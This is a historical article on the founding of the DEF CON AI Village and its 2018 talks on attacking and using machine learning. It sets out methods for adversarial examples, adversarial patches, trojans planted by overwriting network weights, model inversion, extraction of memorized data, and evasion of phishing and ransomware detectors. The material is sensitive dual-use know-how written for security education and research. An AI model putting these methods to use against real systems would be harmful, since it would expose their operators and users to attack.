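# The DEF CON AI Village: its founding and first edition in 2018

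## Who founded the AI Village, and why

The AI Village is a volunteer-run space where people learn to attack, defend and use machine learning systems. It is part of DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, and first ran at DEF CON 26, from 10 to 12 August 2018, in the Caesars Palace hotel. It was still part of the conference eight years later, at DEF CON 34.

Jeff Moss founded DEF CON in 1993, and by 2018 it drew about 25,000 people a year, according to China Daily's *Baidu Security DEF CON accelerates the construction of the Chinese geek community* (2018). Besides the main talks, it has villages, which are volunteer-run areas, each with one subject and its own talks, workshops and contests. 陳 (2018), an employee of Taiwan's finance ministry, singled out the villages in a trip report on that year's conference, *參加「DEF CON 26 資訊安全年會」報告*, because visitors do things there instead of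 sitting through lectures. People picked locks in one village and soldered circuit boards in another. In the Packet Hacking Village, anyone who logged in over an insecure connection could find their account details on a public board, the Wall of Sheep.

### Why machine learning had become a target

Security companies were already selling machine learning in 2018. Malware classifiers learn from large collections of harmful and harmless files to judge whether a new file is malicious, and other models look for signs of an intrusion in network traffic. The security company Endgame (2018) gave both uses as examples when it announced the village in a blog post, *Endgame Presents*, and warned that they also gave attackers new ways in.

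Research in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems, supported the warning. The field's starting date depends on how it is defined. According to *Back in Black* (2021), some researchers trace it to early work on slipping email past spam filters, while a narrower definition would start in 2013, when researchers first demonstrated attacks on neural networks that classify images.

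That problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone alters on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), added a faint pattern to the photograph, too weak for a person to notice, and an image classifier called GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. They computed the pattern directly:

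$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

$x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by a small number $\epsilon$, so every value shifts by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but an image has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The method worked on a wide variety of models. A maxout network got 89.4 percent of the altered inputs wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

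This is a white-box attack, because the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and parameters and uses it to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which came out the month before the village opened, makes the same distinction. Keeping a classifier's parameters secret isn't enough to protect it, because a black-box attacker can often still send it inputs and use the outputs to develop an attack. 陳 described one such method, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. The attacker queries an online image recognition service, trains a substitute model on the answers, finds adversarial examples for the substitute, and sends them to the real service.

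All of these are evasion attacks, which fool a trained model while it is in use. Another example is altering a harmful file until a malware classifier accepts it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the data used to train the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the attacker controls some of the training data. This is more plausible than it sounds for a malware classifier, because its makers have to collect files that criminals wrote. NIST, the US standards agency, still sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy.

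### Who the founders were

Accounts of the founding differ. According to the AI Village's *Leadership Team* page, Sven Cattell founded the village in 2018 and has run it ever since. Losey, a lawyer who took part in its 2023 contest, also calls Cattell the founder. But the speaker biography in InfoconDB's *Ariel Herbert-Voss* lists Herbert-Voss as co-founder and co-organizer, and RSA Conference's *Clarence Chio* lists Chio as "Founder and Co-Chair". Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so Herbert-Voss and Chio probably made these claims themselves, and the biographies seem to date from after the event.

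A better witness is the recording of the AI Village's *Opening Remarks* from DEF CON 26. The first speaker gives the name Clarence, describes himself as one of the co-chairs and names Sven as another. Four more people then introduce themselves as part of the core team or have a job in it:

- Bobby Filar, a data scientist at Endgame, who urged the audience to try the village's contest;
- Ariel Herbert-Voss, a doctoral student at Harvard;
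- Cattell himself, also a data scientist at Endgame, who apparently kept the books;
- a hacker who went by Delta Zero and worked on the selection of talks.

The automatic transcript garbles the surnames, but the first names and employers match the printed programme. Clarence mentions other core team members without naming them, and nobody uses the word "founder".

The AI Village probably had a smaller outing in Beijing in May 2018, three months before Las Vegas, at DEF CON China (Beta), the first DEF CON outside the United States. The village's page for Beijing lists sessions on Saturday 12 May and Sunday 13 May. Those dates fit the Beta event, which ran on 11–13 May 2018, according to EyeShenzhen's *Report about DEFCON China (Beta)* (2018), and 12 May was a Saturday that year. The page is headed "DEF CON China 1", but DEF CON China 1.0 ran from 31 May to 2 June 2019, according to InfoconDB's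 *DEF CON China 1.0*. Chio taught a workshop at the Beijing village and Herbert-Voss gave a talk. Cattell's name is not on the programme.

The village could still have been Cattell's idea, but this evidence makes it hard to treat Chio and Herbert-Voss as people who joined later to help. The safest description is that a small group started the village, with Chio and Cattell as co-chairs in August 2018, and that Cattell stayed in charge. Neither the opening remarks nor Endgame's announcements explain who first proposed the village or how the group got a room from DEF CON.

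The three had rather different backgrounds. Cattell was a mathematician. According to his biography in the AI Village (2018) programme, he finished a doctorate in algebraic topology in 2016 (Losey gives the university as Johns Hopkins) and moved straight into machine learning "to work on something useful to people". He did postdoctoral work on medical data before Endgame hired him. At the first edition he spoke about stickers that fool image classifiers.

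Herbert-Voss had spent a lot of time thinking about deep learning from the perspective of computational neuroscience before specialising in deep learning, cybersecurity and mathematical optimization at Harvard. Herbert-Voss also gave a talk on hardening models against attack. Chio was probably the best connected of the three. He had two Stanford degrees and a new book on machine learning and security, and he ran "Data Mining for Cyber Security", a meetup he described as the largest gathering of security data scientists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

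Delta Zero also spoke at the main conference. 陳 heard the talk, which was about using synthetic speech to get past voice authentication and covered tests against Apple's Siri and a Microsoft speaker recognition service.

### What the organizers wanted

In 2018 the village described itself as a place for experts in AI, security or both to learn about and discuss the use and misuse of AI in security. The main source for this wording is Endgame's blog, but Endgame doesn't seem to have written it, because Czech Technical University's *Sebastian García gives a workshop in DEFCON* has the same sentences and 陳 gives them in Chinese almost word for word. The longer version in Endgame's post adds two further dangers, attacks on the image recognition in self-driving cars and the extraction of confidential training data from a model already in use.

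A second aim was to get past the sales talk about AI. In a press release of 31 July, Endgame (2018) wrote that researchers from several organizations had come together to "cut through the marketing hype around AI" and discuss how to use it safely. Endgame was itself a vendor, and the release went on to advertise its platform. But Chio had a similar complaint, and promised students at the Beijing workshop that they would leave with an upgraded "machine learning B.S. detector" for any product advertised as impenetrable because of machine learning. Students there poisoned models and built adversarial inputs against malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and web application firewalls, with as little lecturing as possible.

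The organizers also wanted to teach security practitioners who didn't know machine learning. Endgame's post advertised introductory workshops on using and misusing models, along with talks on red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker, with permission. The contest was open to anyone, and in the *Opening Remarks* Clarence recommended it even to people who only knew how to use a computer.

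The organizers received about 50 talk proposals and seem to have turned away around half of them for lack of time. Because the room had a capacity limit, they also asked visitors to give up their seats after two or three talks if a queue formed.

### How much of it was Endgame?

Endgame called itself "one of the founding organizers". Two years later, Jeff Moss, under his handle The Dark Tangent, posted a notice from the village on the conference's forum in *AI Village at DEF CON 28*. In it, the village said that no single company sponsored it and that it intended to keep it that way. The two statements may conflict.

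Endgame had a large presence in the village in 2018. Cattell and Filar, two of the five people who introduced themselves at the opening, worked there. The company's press release lists two talks in the village, one by Cattell and one by Mark Mager, and an exhibit of EMBER, its open malware dataset and classifier. It also lists Filar on the panel about offensive machine learning, and Hyrum Anderson and Amanda Rousseau on the panel about malware analysis.

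Endgame accounted for only a minority of the programme, though. The AI Village page lists 25 accepted talks, exhibits and workshops, two of them by Endgame's staff, and nine panel seats, three of them held by Endgame. (The page is dated 1 August 2018, which is not the date of the event, and its list of exhibits omits EMBER.) Speakers came from Microsoft, Intel, MITRE and several universities. Sophos and Cylance each gave a talk too, and a company running a private showcase would probably not have invited them, since they sold their own malware detection.

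Endgame would also have had little reason to hide a sponsorship. A security consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, ran the IoT Village at the same conference, and 陳 noted this without surprise. The AI Village's organizers had instead set up a non-profit in California and were asking for donations and selling merchandise. The later statement is therefore compatible with what happened in 2018, as long as "sponsored" means paid for and controlled. Endgame supplied people and got publicity in return. It is unclear whether it also supplied money, because its announcements and the opening remarks don't cover who paid for what.

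### The other venues of 2018

The AI Village's aim of bringing experts together was close to that of another 2018 event, ScAINet. The computing association USENIX held the first ScAINet, a one-day symposium on security and AI, in Atlanta on 11 May 2018. Parker-Wood (2018), in *USENIX Security and AI Networking Conference*, counted 122 attendees, from security companies and universities, and described the purpose as bridging the two communities. An academic from Georgia Tech chaired it with a research leader from Symantec, the security company that was its founding sponsor. The format was very different from the AI Village's, as ScAINet consisted of invited talks and had no contest that a beginner could walk into.

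DEF CON 26 also had a separate CAAD Village, named for the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. Its organizer was GeekPwn, a hacking contest from the Chinese security company KEEN. GeekPwn had been interested in the subject since at least 2016, when Goodfellow showed its audience the panda, according to a TechNode (2018) article that GeekPwn paid for. Goodfellow co-directed the 2018 competition with Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The competition offered $100,000 in prizes and took place mostly online, with a live showcase in Las Vegas.

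The forum user LG_Cat posted the rules of the live contest in advance. Each team brought an image classifier. In each of six rounds, a team received an image it had not seen before and had to alter it so that another team's classifier would label it as an object the judges had chosen. Six teams took part, and one from Tsinghua University won (KEEN, 2018). The CAAD Village itself was in the Flamingo hotel, where researchers gave ten talks on subjects such as attacks on speech recognition and malware that evades antivirus software. Visitors could therefore see adversarial examples at both the CAAD Village and the AI Village that weekend.

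Both groups believed they were running the first capture the flag contest (in which players solve security puzzles for points) in machine learning. Clarence told the audience at the opening that there had never been one before, and KEEN called GeekPwn's the world's first in its press release. It isn't entirely clear which started first. LG_Cat's post lists the GeekPwn contest as starting at 10 a.m. on 10 August, four hours before the AI Village's, but KEEN later dated its event to 11 August. The contests were also very different. In GeekPwn's, six pre-qualified teams attacked each other's classifiers, while the AI Village set about 50 questions that anyone could try.

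## The 2018 talks on attacking machine learning systems

The AI Village programme for 2018 lists 21 presentations, three exhibits, two panels and one workshop. Judging by the abstracts, seven of the presentations were about the security or safety of machine learning itself, thirteen were about using AI to defend or attack other things, and one was about social bias. Someone else could easily count a talk or two differently. "DeepPhish", for example, is among the thirteen because it used AI to write phishing links, but the links were meant to get past detectors that use machine learning.

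Heather Lawrence, a data scientist who went by infosecanon, gave the broadest of the seven talks. Her survey covered the blind spots of machine learning, how people generate adversarial examples, and the black-box testing techniques of the time.

### Cattell's adversarial stickers

Sven Cattell, one of the co-chairs, wanted to put an adversarial patch on the volunteers' T-shirts. An adversarial patch, or sticker, is a printed image meant to make a classifier report a class the attacker chooses whenever the image appears in a scene. After about two months the patch still didn't work well, so in his talk he explained the method and his trouble reproducing it. The main record of the talk is AI Village's recording, *Adversarial Stickers*. Its automatic transcript garbles many words, so his figures as given here are approximate.

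Cattell began with the flaws in the panda example. To change pixels in the real world, an attacker would have to intercept the camera's output and alter it before it reached the classifier. Someone with that much access probably has easier ways into the system. The attacker also computes the pattern for a single photograph, but every image from a camera on a moving car is different.

This is a little too sweeping. Brown, Mané and colleagues had already noted in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that Kurakin and colleagues had printed altered images that still fooled classifiers under different lighting, and that Athalye and colleagues had shown how to 3D-print a turtle that a network would take for a rifle. Cattell himself mentioned research on stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign, though he thought they worked badly in practice and needed a weak classifier.

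Brown and colleagues, who were at Google, used a patch that completely replaces part of the image and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. In their demonstration, a network called VGG16 classified a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. Their explanation is that a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label in training, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object.

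Cattell's program for making a patch had three parts. The sticker was an image that started as an existing picture or grey noise, with a mask that set its shape. The placer pasted copies of the sticker onto a batch of images, rotating, shifting and scaling each copy at random within set limits. The trainer then ran the images through a classifier and computed a loss, which was low when the classifier reported the target class. Every step from the sticker to the loss was smooth, so the trainer could compute a gradient, as in the panda attack, and use it to change the sticker in small steps that lowered the loss, a method called gradient descent. The classifier's parameters stayed fixed throughout, whereas ordinary training changes them and leaves the images alone.

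In slightly simplified notation, the goal that Brown and colleagues set is

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, and the attacker wants the one that maximizes the whole expression. The program randomly draws a training image $x$, a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and a location $l$ in the image, with $t$ and $l$ drawn from set ranges. $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the picture the placer produces by transforming the patch and pasting it onto the image. $P(\hat{y} \mid \ldots)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $\hat{y}$. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the random draws, so the best patch works well across many backgrounds, positions and angles. The trainer reached the same goal by lowering a loss that falls as this probability rises.

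The formula works only if the attacker can see the classifier's internals. For a black-box attack, the attacker trains one patch against several known models and hopes that it also works on the unknown one. Cattell tried training the patch on one model after another, and on all of them at once by adding up their losses. Training on all of them at once was about seven times faster on his two graphics cards but produced worse patches.

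### Why the T-shirts didn't work

Cattell got the attack working only on CIFAR, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. He trained a sticker on four small networks and apparently tested it on a fifth. The sticker was somewhat effective when it covered 20 percent of the picture, but it had to cover about 40 percent to work well.

A sticker that large may simply have hidden the object. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide to a software library for testing models, warns evaluators about this. Hiding the object could explain a wrong answer, but not why the classifier chose the target class. The transcript doesn't make clear whether Cattell counted any wrong answer or only the target class, and he doesn't seem to have described a test with a meaningless sticker of the same size. Brown and colleagues did have a control, a picture of a real toaster, and it worked much less well than their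 patch.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of ordinary photographs, Cattell's sticker succeeded only about 10 percent of the time, well below what he expected from the paper. He had trained it on four ready-made networks and tested it on others. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 classes, so 10 percent would be far above chance if he counted only hits on the target class. A classifier apparently classified the design printed on the T-shirts as a conch shell, which wasn't the target. Cattell blamed this partly on the printing, which lost the fine detail.

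Cattell also complained about rotation. Training failed when he let the placer turn the sticker by up to 90 degrees either way. He had understood the paper to mean that a patch works at any angle, but he found that its code turned the patch by only about 15 degrees either way. The exact figure is uncertain. *craft_attack_patch.py*, a program for attacking classifiers of skin images, has a limit of 22.5 degrees and appears to be adapted from the original code, since it still has a comment about toasters. Cattell was right that the range was narrow, whichever figure is correct.

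He was less fair to the paper. In their conclusion, Brown and colleagues claim only that their patches work regardless of scale or location, and in the caption to their printable sticker they recommend keeping it within 20 degrees of vertical. However, they also write that the patches work "under a wide variety of transformations", which could suggest his reading.

A more important difference is that the toaster demonstration was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks on which Brown and colleagues had trained the patch. Cattell wanted a black-box attack that also survived printing. When Brown and colleagues tried that combination on a phone app, the patch worked only some of the time, and only when it took up a large part of the picture. They also reported that black-box patches have to be bigger. Cattell's disappointing results with the T-shirts are therefore fairly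 consistent with the paper. His ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with it, since Brown and colleagues also tested black-box patches on ImageNet and considered them effective.

Cattell presented all this as a null result and said he might have made a mistake. He didn't know how closely his models resembled those in the paper. He had put his code on GitHub and promised a blog post explaining what went wrong, but it isn't clear that he ever published one. He told the audience that if he had a specific network to attack, he would train on that network alone.

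One person's failure to replicate the method in two months is weak evidence against it, and later work mostly supported it. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a benchmark of patches optimised on several models at once so that they would also work on others. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes the original attack as "highly robust and practical". Cattell's difficulties were not unusual, though. According to HEART's *Creating Adversarial Patches*, training a patch can be tedious and may never converge.

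Researchers have since tested patches well beyond tabletop photographs. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* describes tests of printed patches in a desert against models that find objects in aerial and satellite images. Both attacks and defences were still active subjects in October 2025, when Liu and Xu (2025) surveyed them in *From Vulnerability to Robustness*.

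### Attacks on the weights and the software

Raphael Norwitz, a recent Columbia graduate, attacked a running model's weights instead of its input. His talk, "StuxNNet", was named after Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Malware that randomly overwrites an ordinary program's instructions usually crashes the program. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are only numbers, so malware can overwrite them and the network will keep running but give different answers.

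The more useful version of the attack adds a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. The attacker retrains a copy of the network to respond to the trigger, compares it with the original, and has the malware overwrite the weights that differ. A large download could expose the malware, so Norwitz looked for the smallest change that would work. AI Village's *StuxNNet* abstract reports that changing about 1 percent of the network was enough, using about 1 percent of the training data. This worked on a network that reads handwritten digits and on one that detects malicious PDF files.

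Undated slides for *StuxNNet*, probably from an earlier presentation, give more detail. Norwitz and Kim changed 427 of the PDF detector's 107,400 weights. They also tried the attack with synthetic data, because many attackers wouldn't have the real training data. The altered network then classified only 59 percent of ordinary files correctly, compared with 94 percent when they used the real data, and so many errors would probably attract attention.

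Cattell's objection to pixel attacks also applies here. Malware that can write to another program's memory already has most of the access an attacker needs, and could do plenty of damage without touching a neural network. Norwitz answered that the attack is hard to understand even after someone finds it, because nobody can easily tell what a change to the weights does. That would help an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time.

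Norwitz and Kim later developed the idea with Costales, Mao and others at Columbia in the paper *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. OneFlip, a more recent attack on weights in memory, requires less access. Zeng, one of its creators, told SecurityWeek that the attacker only has to know the weights and run code on the same physical machine, which cloud customers often share.

Kang Li, a professor at the University of Georgia, thought that attackers often didn't need adversarial examples, because AI applications are also ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Li's group had reported vulnerabilities in deep learning frameworks a year earlier, but many developers still didn't know about the danger. Li found strong assumptions about the input format in newly written programs for image classification and voice recognition. An attacker who violated those assumptions could change a program's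 output without knowing anything about adversarial learning.

Li considered such bugs much more severe than any weakness in the model. The examples in the talk ranged from evading a classifier to leaking data and taking over the whole system. Li seems right about immediate damage, since an attacker who controls the machine can do far more than one who gets a single wrong answer from a classifier. But a programmer can usually fix a missing input check in an afternoon, and nobody had a comparable fix for adversarial examples. Researchers are still finding bugs like the ones Li described. In *AI Security at Scale*, a more recent conference talk, Keys recommended treating even the model file as untrusted input.

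### Ransomware detectors

Li Chen of Intel Labs attacked ransomware detectors, a kind of product that many people in the audience used or sold. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Chen first trained several classifiers to recognise it by its behaviour, meaning the files it reads and writes and the changes it makes to the Windows registry. The classifiers were accurate and raised few false alarms, and she then built RD-Fool, a system to evade them.

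RD-Fool uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces fake samples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the fakes become more realistic. RD-Fool combines this with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Chen used the system for both evasion and poisoning. In poisoning, the samples were meant to shift the detector's boundary between harmful and harmless.

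The abstract gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how well RD-Fool worked. This kind of detector analyses a record of behaviour and, unlike a sticker, an altered record is useful to a criminal only if some working piece of ransomware would actually behave that way. Chen judged her samples by how far they had moved from the originals and how well they grouped with other samples. These are reasonable measures of realism, but they don't show that the ransomware would still run.

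### Getting the training data back out

Ariel Herbert-Voss thought that adversarial examples were getting too much attention. In the AI Village talk *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit*, Herbert-Voss called them "very messy" because researchers kept breaking each other's defences. The talk then moved on to attacks that steal data. A model trained on medical records or private emails can reveal some of them in its answers.

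One such attack is model inversion. Suppose a company offers a face recognition service, and an attacker knows a person's name but not their face. The attacker submits an image, checks the service's confidence score for that name, changes the image to raise the score, and repeats. After enough rounds, the image can resemble the person's face in the training data. Herbert-Voss showed a recovered face next to the original, but apologised for not having a live demonstration.

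Another attack extracts private data that a model has memorized. A language model trained on emails may have memorized a credit card number from one of them, and an attacker who knows the format of card numbers can search the model's predictions for likely matches. *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit* (Herbert-Voss, 2018), a set of slides dated 12 May, also covers stealing a model by training a copy on its outputs.

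The defence that Herbert-Voss recommended was differential privacy. Its standard definition is

$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in C] \le e^{\epsilon} \, \Pr[A(D_2) \in C]$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are two databases that are identical except that only one of them contains your record. $A$ is an algorithm with some randomness in it, such as one that trains a model, and $C$ is any set of possible results. The inequality has to hold with the databases either way round. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, your record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent, so an attacker who sees the result learns very little about whether you were in the data. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the one in the panda formula.)

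In practice this means adding noise and counting queries, because each answer leaks a little more information. Herbert-Voss called the permitted total a privacy budget. If the budget is too high, the data leaks, and if it is too low, the noise makes the answers useless.

Where the noise goes depends on the attack. Against model inversion, Herbert-Voss suggested rounding the confidence values, as a "really dirty" form of differential privacy. Rounding isn't random, so it doesn't meet the definition of differential privacy, but it does make the attacker's search harder. It does little against memorization, since the secret is inside the model. Developers have to address that during training, by limiting the size of the gradient at each step, adding noise to it, and tracking how much of the privacy budget they have used. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, which Herbert-Voss thought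 security people could accept.

Herbert-Voss also warned against relying on encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is designed to preserve the statistical patterns in the data, which are what the attacker wants. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties train a model together without showing each other their data, needs less computation, but one dishonest participant can still plant a backdoor in the shared model. The advice for anyone who runs a public model was mostly to tell users as little as possible, hide the confidence values, and limit the number of queries.

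### Measuring safety

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked on security data science at Microsoft, asked how anyone could tell whether a machine learning system was safe enough. He wanted a framework that would give each system a measurable degree of safety, much as engineers and regulators test a bridge before they open it to the public. He presented the idea as a list of challenges and open questions.

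Cattell's results suggest that this is hard partly because no single percentage can describe how vulnerable a classifier is. His sticker's success depended on its size, the angle, the set of images and the networks he had trained it on. Attackers can pick whatever conditions suit them, so a classifier doesn't face a known range of conditions the way a bridge faces a known range of loads.

Researchers have since partly addressed this problem for patches. *ImageNet-Patch* provides a common set of patches for comparing models. *Patch Attack Invariance* introduced a score, mean Attack Success over Transformations, and systematic tests of how well an attack works as the patch moves and turns relative to the camera. Such a score would have settled most of Cattell's argument about rotation, but someone still has to choose which positions and angles to average over.

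## The 2018 talks, panels and workshop on using AI in security

Thirteen of the presentations covered machine learning as a tool for security work. Most of these speakers used it for defence, but Ivan Torroledo used it to write phishing links and Andy Applebaum used AI to automate a red team.

### Defending networks and computers

Pranshu Bajpai, a doctoral student at Michigan State University, described a monitoring system that the university had run for a year across about 300,000 devices. The university already collected logs from its firewalls, mail servers and wireless network in one place, but the staff couldn't read them all. The system counted how many log entries arrived per second.

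Bajpai (2018), in *Holy BATSense! Deploying TBATS Machine Learning Algorithm to Detect Security Events*, described using a forecasting method called TBATS to detect unusual log traffic. Once a day, TBATS used the hourly averages from the past 14 days, 336 numbers, to predict the next 24. It can handle the daily and weekly cycles in log traffic together. Every hour, a script compared the real count with the forecast and alerted the staff if the count was much too high or too low. The staff set the limits based on how many alerts they could tolerate.

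Bajpai reported about one true alarm a day and one false alarm a week, so roughly seven in eight alerts were true. But he counted anything that needed a response as a true alarm, including an attempt to overload the border firewall, a children's camp that crowded the wireless network, and a logging program that repeated the same error message until someone restarted it. The slides don't include a separate count of attacks.

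Bajpai admitted that the system also missed any attack too small to change the totals. Some false alarms came from monthly jobs, and he warned that if staff switched off alerts on those days, attackers could choose the same days to hide. The script also replaced missing data with zeros, so a gap in the logs entered the forecast as an hour with no activity.

Mark Mager of Endgame detected ransomware by its ransom notes. He thought existing detectors either took too long or looked only at program files and missed some infections. Ransomware nearly always leaves a note, because victims have to know whom to pay. Mager trained a model to recognize these notes and built a detector around it. Elastic's write-up, *Stop and Step Away from the Data*, describes the detector as an experimental prototype and links to the code. Li Chen's RD-Fool was meant to disguise how ransomware treats files and the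 registry, which wouldn't hide a note. But a criminal could reword the note or leave it only after encrypting the files.

Rob Brandon of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton wanted to help reverse engineers, who read a program's machine code to work out what it does. The recording, AI Village's *JMPgate*, has the same name as the tool he released. He trained a neural network to reproduce machine code. When the network reaches the end of a segment, the state of its neurons is a list of numbers that summarizes the segment. The distance between two segments is then

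$$d(u, v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two lists. A small distance means that the segments are similar, so an analyst can find code from a standard library and skip it. Other models can also use the lists, for example to identify the settings of the compiler that produced the code. This suggests a limitation. If the lists reveal compiler settings, they reflect how someone built the code as well as what it does, and the same function compiled in two ways might not match.

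Alex Long, a programmer at the antivirus company Sophos, thought the field had treated machine learning too much as a research problem. Researchers work with small, tidy datasets, while an antivirus company receives millions of suspicious files a day. According to the AI Village programme, Long would demonstrate the system Sophos had built on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. It had to let analysts retrieve a single file and let researchers analyse the whole collection. Cost was also a concern: "Will my boss have a heart-attack when he sees my AWS bill?"

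Brian Genz, who hunted for intruders at a large financial company, needed labelled examples of attacks to train a detector, and he got them from the company's own red team. In AI Village's recording, *Generating Labeled Data From Adversary Simulations with MITRE ATT&CK*, he describes how his colleagues smuggled data out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet names. They first visited an agreed web address, so Genz knew when to look in the logs. One such exercise apparently gave him about 300 rows of known malicious activity. The red team would probably break in again without warning, and he hoped to catch them with a model trained on those rows. He worried that a model trained on the traffic of one hacking tool would miss the traffic of another.

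Genz spoke early on Sunday morning. In the recording, he asked everyone to introduce themselves, but quickly changed his mind and asked for a show of hands instead. He wanted to know who hunted for threats, who analysed data with anything other than Excel, and who ran simulated attacks. He had cut some of his machine learning material after hearing other talks, because he didn't want to cram in a complicated algorithm.

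The six remaining talks were about malware, network attacks and software flaws. Matt Maisel of Cylance compared ways to find a malware sample's closest relatives, and Mansour Ahmadi presented a malware detector that runs on an Android phone. Fedor Sakharov's team had tried to classify web traffic as harmful or harmless, but switched to looking for unusual requests. Andrew Morris looked for unusual scanning across the internet and tried to match it to security news. Chris Gardner trained a chatbot to type test inputs into programs to look for bugs, and TonTon Huang turned Ethereum smart contracts into coloured images so that an image classifier could check them for flaws.

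### DeepPhish

Torroledo worked for the security company Cyxtera, which sold protection against phishing. He wanted to know what would happen if phishers used machine learning too. According to AI Village's *DeepPhish*, the algorithm raised one attacker's effectiveness from 0.69 to 20.9 percent and another's from 4.91 to 36.28 percent.

These figures have nothing to do with how many people fell for the links. Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing detection enhanced through machine learning techniques*, a patent they applied for about two weeks before the talk, defined effectiveness as

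$$\frac{\text{the attacker's URLs that avoid detection}}{\text{all known URLs from that attacker}}$$

The patent has a separate measure, the success rate, for the share of URLs (web addresses) that lead to stolen login details. Clark (2018), who summarized the DeepPhish paper in the newsletter *ImportAI 99* in June, also took the figures to be about getting past automated detection.

The detector was the team's own. Correa Bahnsen, in *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, a set of slides by Torroledo's colleague, shows how the experiment worked:

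1. The team took 1.1 million confirmed phishing URLs from PhishTank, a public collection. They identified two attackers by looking for URLs with similar wording on the same hacked websites.
2. They ran each attacker's URLs through the detector and kept the ones it missed.
3. They joined these into one long text and trained a neural network to predict the next character.
4. The network then wrote new text one character at a time. The team cut it into pieces, filtered them, and attached each piece to the name of a website that the attacker had already hacked.

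The new URLs could look odd. One contained "arendipemto" where the real ones had "atendimento", Portuguese for customer service. A careful reader might notice the misspelling, but few people read that far into a link. The team doesn't seem to have tested the URLs on people.

The slides give totals of 1,009 URLs for the first attacker and 102 for the second, so the starting figures of 0.69 and 4.91 percent represent only about seven and five URLs. If the network learned only from those, it had very little training data.

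The comparison probably also exaggerates the improvement. The detector missed about 1.1 percent of phishing URLs in tests on URLs it hadn't seen before, but only 0.24 percent of the whole PhishTank collection, probably because it had trained on many of them. That made the attackers' old URLs unusually easy to catch, while the ones from DeepPhish were new. But this can't explain a rise to 20.9 percent, so the network had apparently learned something useful about which URLs the detector tended to miss.

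The team later retrained the detector to deal with DeepPhish, and fewer of the generated URLs got through, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared*. Correa Bahnsen concluded that anti-phishing technology with AI "will always come out on top". This conclusion is far too strong for one experiment in which the same company ran both sides. A criminal could train again on the URLs that still got through, and the patent describes this cycle. The team also left out spear-phishing, which targets particular people, because there were too few known examples to learn from.

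### Planning an attack automatically

Applebaum worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organization that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. In his AI Village talk, *Automated Planning for the Automated Red Team*, he began with the problem that red teams are expensive and vary in quality. To address this, MITRE developed CALDERA, a free program that combines ATT&CK techniques into a complete attack on a network whose owner has agreed to the test.

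It borrows from automated planning, one of the older branches of AI. A planner takes a goal and a list of possible actions, each with a description of what must be true before it and what will be true after it. Suppose the goal is to copy a file from a server. Copying the file requires access to the server, access requires an administrator's password, and one way to get a password is to search the memory of a computer that the attacker already controls. A planner can work out that the program should search the memory, then log in to the server, then copy the file.

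Planning an attack is hard because the attacker doesn't know the network in advance. A search might turn up no password, or one for a different server. Applebaum had already worked on this uncertainty in an earlier MITRE planner, which combined classical planning with Markov decision processes and Monte Carlo simulations. Markov decision processes give a probability to each possible result of an action, and Monte Carlo simulations play out many random futures to show which choices tend to work. In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2021), Miller, Alford, Applebaum and colleagues went further and argued that imitating an attacker is a problem of acting as well as planning.

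Isao Takaesu, a Japanese security engineer, exhibited a more aggressive tool, Deep Exploit. It worked with Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. According to Takaesu's description, it checked every open port, where a server accepts connections, and then used machine learning to pick the right attack and run it. He called it fully automated but gave no success rate.

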